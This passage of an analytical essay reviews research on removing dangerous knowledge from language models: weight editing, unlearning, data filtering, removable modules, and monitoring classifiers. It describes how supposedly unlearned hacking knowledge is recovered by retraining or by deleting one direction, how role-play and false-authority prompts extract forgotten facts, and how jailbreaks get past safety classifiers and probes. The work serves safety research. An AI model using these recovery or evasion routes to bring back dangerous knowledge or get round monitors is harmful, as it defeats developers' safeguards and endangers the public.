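The remaining explanation is that some domains consist mostly of facts and others of skills. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how much individual training documents influence a model's answers. The models relied more heavily on particular documents for factual questions than for reasoning questions, where they drew on a more general set. A document that helped with one math problem also tended to help with others of the same type. If finding security flaws works the same way, removing the documents about hacking would leave most of the skill in place, which fits the large gain in hacking ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept after Moonshot filtered its data.

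Neither of the main studies in this section could detect such a difference, because they measured cybersecurity only with multiple-choice questions.

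## What the findings mean for removing dangerous knowledge

A developer who doesn't want a model to have certain dangerous knowledge can edit the weights that hold it, make the model unlearn it after training, filter it out of the training data, or train the model to keep it in a removable module. Each strategy depends on a different kind of localization, so a domain can suit one strategy but not another.

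### What each strategy assumes

Removing knowledge by editing the weights where it is located requires a small set of weights to hold that knowledge and little else. Nobody has shown this for any domain in an ordinarily trained model, and even most single facts are not stored this compactly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A Chinese news account of their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that for 15 of 18 facts, deleting the fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons. One of the models they studied has about 460,000 neurons.

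If a domain has 2,000 facts and each depends on 150 neurons, the facts would need 300,000 neurons without any sharing, or about two thirds of those in the model. Many facts must therefore share neurons, and some of this sharing crosses subjects. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. A developer who switched off this neuron to remove the fact about hacking would also weaken the model's knowledge of who wrote the Gospel.

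Unlearning after training only requires that the target knowledge be separable from the knowledge we want to keep, however widely it is spread through the model. Knowledge of Harry Potter is probably separable. Biology is partly separable, since the unlearning method RMU left college biology almost intact but destroyed introductory virology. Facts about cybersecurity look about as separable as facts about biology. We can't say whether chemistry is separable, because the unlearning experiments didn't report what happened to harmless chemistry. We can't say for hacking skill either, because nobody has checked whether an unlearned model is worse at real attacks.

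Data filtering works only if a classifier can recognize the texts that teach the knowledge and the remaining texts don't teach it too. Specialist findings in biology meet both conditions fairly well, as *Deep Ignorance* showed. Hacking skill fails the second because ordinary debugging seems to teach much of it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in that skill after Moonshot's cuts. Famous facts also fail the second condition. If a filter dropped every article about the Space Needle, thousands of travel pages would still mention that it is in Seattle.

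Removable modules need training texts labeled well enough to route them to the right module. GRAM's results with half the labels missing suggest that modules tolerate missing labels better than a filter does. But a module can't hold knowledge that the core has already learned from general text. A virology paper is easy to label, but it is hard to find a label that fits all the texts from which a model learns to read code carefully.

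| Strategy | What it assumes | Where this holds | Where it fails or is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing located weights | A few weights hold the knowledge and little else | No domain so far | Fails even for most single facts |
| Unlearning after training | Some change to the weights removes the knowledge and spares the rest | Harry Potter, probably | Holds only in part for biology and cybersecurity facts; unknown for chemistry and hacking skill |
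| Data filtering | A classifier recognizes the texts, and no other texts teach the same things | Specialist findings in biology | Fails for much of hacking skill; unclear for chemistry |
| Removable modules | Labels are good enough to route texts by | Harry Potter; papers on virology, nuclear physics and security, in small models | Doubtful for hacking skill; untested for chemistry |

### Whether unlearning removes information

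Even if a domain is separable, an unlearning method may fail to separate it. Deeb and Roger tested three methods, including RMU, on facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. After retraining on some of the forgotten facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the others. This result is for facts the model learned in its initial training, and for unlearning that lowered its accuracy on knowledge it should keep by no more than 5%.

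The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, the unlearned one would score 61.6%, keeping 81% of the original's margin above chance. By either measure, the unlearned model retained most of the knowledge.

The methods seem to be bad at removing knowledge of any kind, so we can infer little from their failures about whether a domain is localized or diffuse. When Deeb and Roger raised RMU's strength until accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten. If these facts were hard to remove because they were entangled with other knowledge, giving up that other knowledge should have made removal possible.

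The exception was a set of random birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for dangerous knowledge.

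Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examines how knowledge stays hidden inside models that various groups had trained to forget the WMDP cybersecurity material. According to 凤凰网, there were 23 such models, and some scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. On questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first most of the time.

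They found two ways of hiding an answer:

- **A trigger.** When the model reads text about cybersecurity, something disrupts its internal computation. The methods with the lowest test scores worked like this.
- **A block near the output.** The model arrives at the answer in its middle layers, and the last layers push it down. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR did this by driving neurons that are active on all text to between 3 and 50 times their usual strength, or hundreds of times for TAR.

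More than 14 of the models probably contained hidden knowledge. With two trigger methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer came first on only 32% to 47% of questions, so those models seem to be among the other nine. After Shone and Dunlap projected a single direction out of these models' activity, the figure rose to 72% to 84%. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to bring some of the right answers back to first place, so the change that hides a fact can be more compact than the storage of the fact itself.

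### Newer methods

More recent tests give little reason to think that newer methods do better. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, August 2026). One of the methods, AltPO, dates from 2025 and also rewards the model for giving plausible alternative answers.

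A second language model then used eight kinds of prompt, such as role play and false claims of authority, to try to extract the answers to 40 questions, and it rewrote any prompt that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful extraction. *Forget Quality*, the standard measure in the table, is close to 1 when the model responds to questions about the forgotten authors much like a model that never learned about them.

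| Method | Forget Quality | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

By this measure unlearning barely protected the model, and the newest method did no better than NPO. This is a little surprising, because the model had learned about the authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger had found that unlearning worked best on knowledge learned that way.

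The attack figures are probably too high, though. Gupta and colleagues report no success rate for a model that never learned about the authors in the test questions, so we don't know how many answers an attacker could get right by luck. In their main example, the model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have guessed from the surname. A person who checked ten replies by hand agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the scoring model had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak.

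The problem may also lie in Forget Quality. Prompts in the study's "direct" category succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, about as often as the more elaborate ones, so the models may never have stopped answering. With only 40 questions, two models can also look alike on a statistical measure simply because the sample is small. Translating the questions into seven other languages, without any attack, produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, although the researchers measured leakage differently there.

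*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On three of its four models, retraining restored the most knowledge for the methods that had looked best beforehand. But such figures can overstate how much forgotten knowledge returns. After gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B, retraining raised the score on the forgotten material by 16.5 points, but most of that gain came from repairing a badly damaged model, whose general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%.

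*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that fine-tuning on school math problems raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods, but only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine when someone read them. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or gibberish. This is less of a problem for Deeb and Roger's result because nobody could guess the facts they tested, so a model can beat chance on them only if its weights contain something about them.

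*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* discusses a more promising idea, which is to train a second model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. Knowledge that never appears in those outputs has no obvious way to reach the second model. But this takes much more compute than an ordinary edit, and any dangerous knowledge that still appears in the outputs can pass to the second model.

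Developers also lack an agreed way to compare methods. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes forgetting from suppression. No standard benchmark includes an attacker who has the weights and knows which method the developer used.

### Knowledge that is hard to rediscover

If removal is this difficult, developers might wonder whether it is worth attempting. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues that it is, at least for some knowledge. The argument goes roughly like this:

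1. Some knowledge is very hard to work out by thinking. Much of virology is like this, because somebody had to do the experiments.
2. If such knowledge is missing from a model's weights, and nobody supplies it, the model can't use it, however well it reasons.
3. Removing it therefore protects against malicious users, and also against a model that pursues goals of its own.

Step 2 separates removal from refusal training; the latter leaves the knowledge available to anyone who finds a new jailbreak. Roger groups facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it, with virology. Known types of software flaw are different because a capable model could probably rediscover them with enough thinking time. If the developer monitors the model's written reasoning, Roger would also remove those from models that don't work on security.

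This division is close to the one that matters for filtering. A finding that no other text implies is easy to filter out and hard to rediscover. The case for removal is therefore strongest for the kind of knowledge that developers are best able to remove, and weakest for hacking skill, which is harder to filter out and easier to rediscover.

Roger is more optimistic than this about skills. Writing Python requires knowledge of its syntax, for example, and a developer could in principle remove that like any other fact. This may be true, but removing the syntax wouldn't do much to prevent hacking without also leaving the model unable to write harmless programs. Roger accepts a similar point, that removal can't help a developer who wants a model to assist students in hacking competitions but not to assist criminals.

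A serious objection to filtering is that models can infer facts that their training data doesn't state. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between various known cities and a city that none of the documents named. The model could still identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. A filter that looked for the word "Paris" would have found nothing to remove. The ability was unreliable, though, particularly in smaller models and for more complex patterns.

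*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found a similar problem with encyclopedia facts. After unlearning, models could infer a supposedly erased fact from related ones, and even related facts that a model held with low confidence made a substantial difference. Developers can unlearn the supporting facts as well, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* reports that this gives much deeper forgetting while the model stays useful. That works for a fictional character's family tree, but in virology many of the supporting facts are ordinary biology, and removing each one makes the model less useful to harmless users. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises the same worry about dual-use subjects generally, where a model may combine harmless information for a harmful purpose.

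This kind of inference works only when the remaining facts determine the missing one, as three distances usually determine a point on a map. Ordinary biological facts rarely determine the result of an experiment that precisely. A protein with 500 amino acids has 9,500 possible single changes (19 alternatives at each position) and about 45 million possible pairs of changes. General principles can rule out many of these without identifying the one a laboratory found to matter. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models scored near chance when each answer was evaluated on its own, which fits this account.

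Those models had only 6.9 billion parameters, however, and Roger warns that a large model might guess what a small one couldn't. A developer who filters the data for a big training run therefore has to get it right the first time. The domains removed by GRAM and by filtering fell further behind the baseline as models grew, which suggests the opposite. But those results stop at 5 billion parameters and measure how well models predict text, not how well they carry out long chains of reasoning. We think Roger's objection is weak for isolated laboratory findings and strong for anything that could be inferred from a good textbook.

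The other objection is that a stronger model could look up the missing knowledge or learn it from the prompt. Roger concedes this and expects the problem to grow as models improve. Roger hopes only that removal would help when AI systems first become both very dangerous and very useful, and doesn't expect it to work against a radically superintelligent system.

Roland and colleagues give two replies in defense of filtering and GRAM. A company that runs its own model can monitor users' prompts and step in before the model produces instructions. And a model that must process millions of tokens of virology for each user is at least more expensive to misuse than one that already contains the knowledge.

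Monitoring prompts is a convincing safeguard when only the developer runs the model, but it fails for published weights because no one is watching the prompts. The effort of supplying the missing knowledge is an obstacle in both cases, but how large an obstacle depends on what the attacker lacks. An attacker who needs a single finding can paste in an abstract of a few hundred tokens, as happened with O'Brien's filtered models, while one who doesn't know which findings matter would have to supply much of the field or learn enough virology to choose.

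### Options for a diffuse domain

When a developer can't separate a dangerous domain from useful knowledge, one option is to remove it anyway and accept the loss of useful ability. The size of that loss varies greatly between domains. Removing introductory virology from a general-purpose assistant would affect medical students and few other people. A model that could no longer find errors in code would lose one of its main commercial uses, and people who defend computer systems would lose a tool. No one has published the measurements a developer would need to estimate the loss for chemistry.

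The developer can also keep the ability and restrict who can use it. It is easiest to restrict access to a whole model or a whole account, but Roland and colleagues consider this too coarse. A biosecurity laboratory that needs virology gets everything else as well, while everyone without that access gets a weaker model for all purposes. Removable modules are meant to let the developer grant access to one domain at a time, but they help only with domains that a module can hold.

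The remaining safeguards leave the knowledge in the model. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers to detect them. Roland and colleagues note that jailbreaks can defeat both safeguards and that developers have to retune them for every release.

A classifier can work even when knowledge is stored diffusely, because it only has to detect the topic. In the two-weight model, the flag worked perfectly even though no change to the weights could safely remove the dangerous answer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes such systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a language model for closer review. Anthropic's version reads all the layers, covers both the request and the reply, and looks for chemical, biological,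 radiological and nuclear misuse. It did well against testers who tried to get past it.

Google DeepMind's version reads one middle layer and checks only the request, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks still got past every method the company tried more than 1% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though a company that monitors its accounts should notice long before the hundredth attempt. Cybersecurity may be the harder domain here too, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, but the two systems differ in too many ways to tell from comparing them.

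In practice, developers combine several of these measures. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey from a research organization that studies AI governance, appeared in August 2026 and identifies five current practices:

- **In the model:** filtering the initial training data, and techniques applied in later training.
- **In deployment:** monitoring use, and controlling access.
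- **In governance:** testing the model before deployment, to inform the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards.

Filtering is the only method certain to depend on which training data contains the knowledge and whether the model can learn it from other data. Monitoring and access control work just as well for a diffuse domain as for a localized one, but both require the developer to keep control of the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without a classifier, and the developer can't withdraw it. A company that wants to publish the weights of a model with strong programming skills therefore has few options for limiting dangerous cybersecurity knowledge.

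Testing before release matters most for such models, and only asking them questions isn't enough if the developer has used unlearning. Several of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined would have seemed safe on a multiple-choice test about cyberattacks, but a user with the weights could have undone much of the unlearning by deleting one direction.
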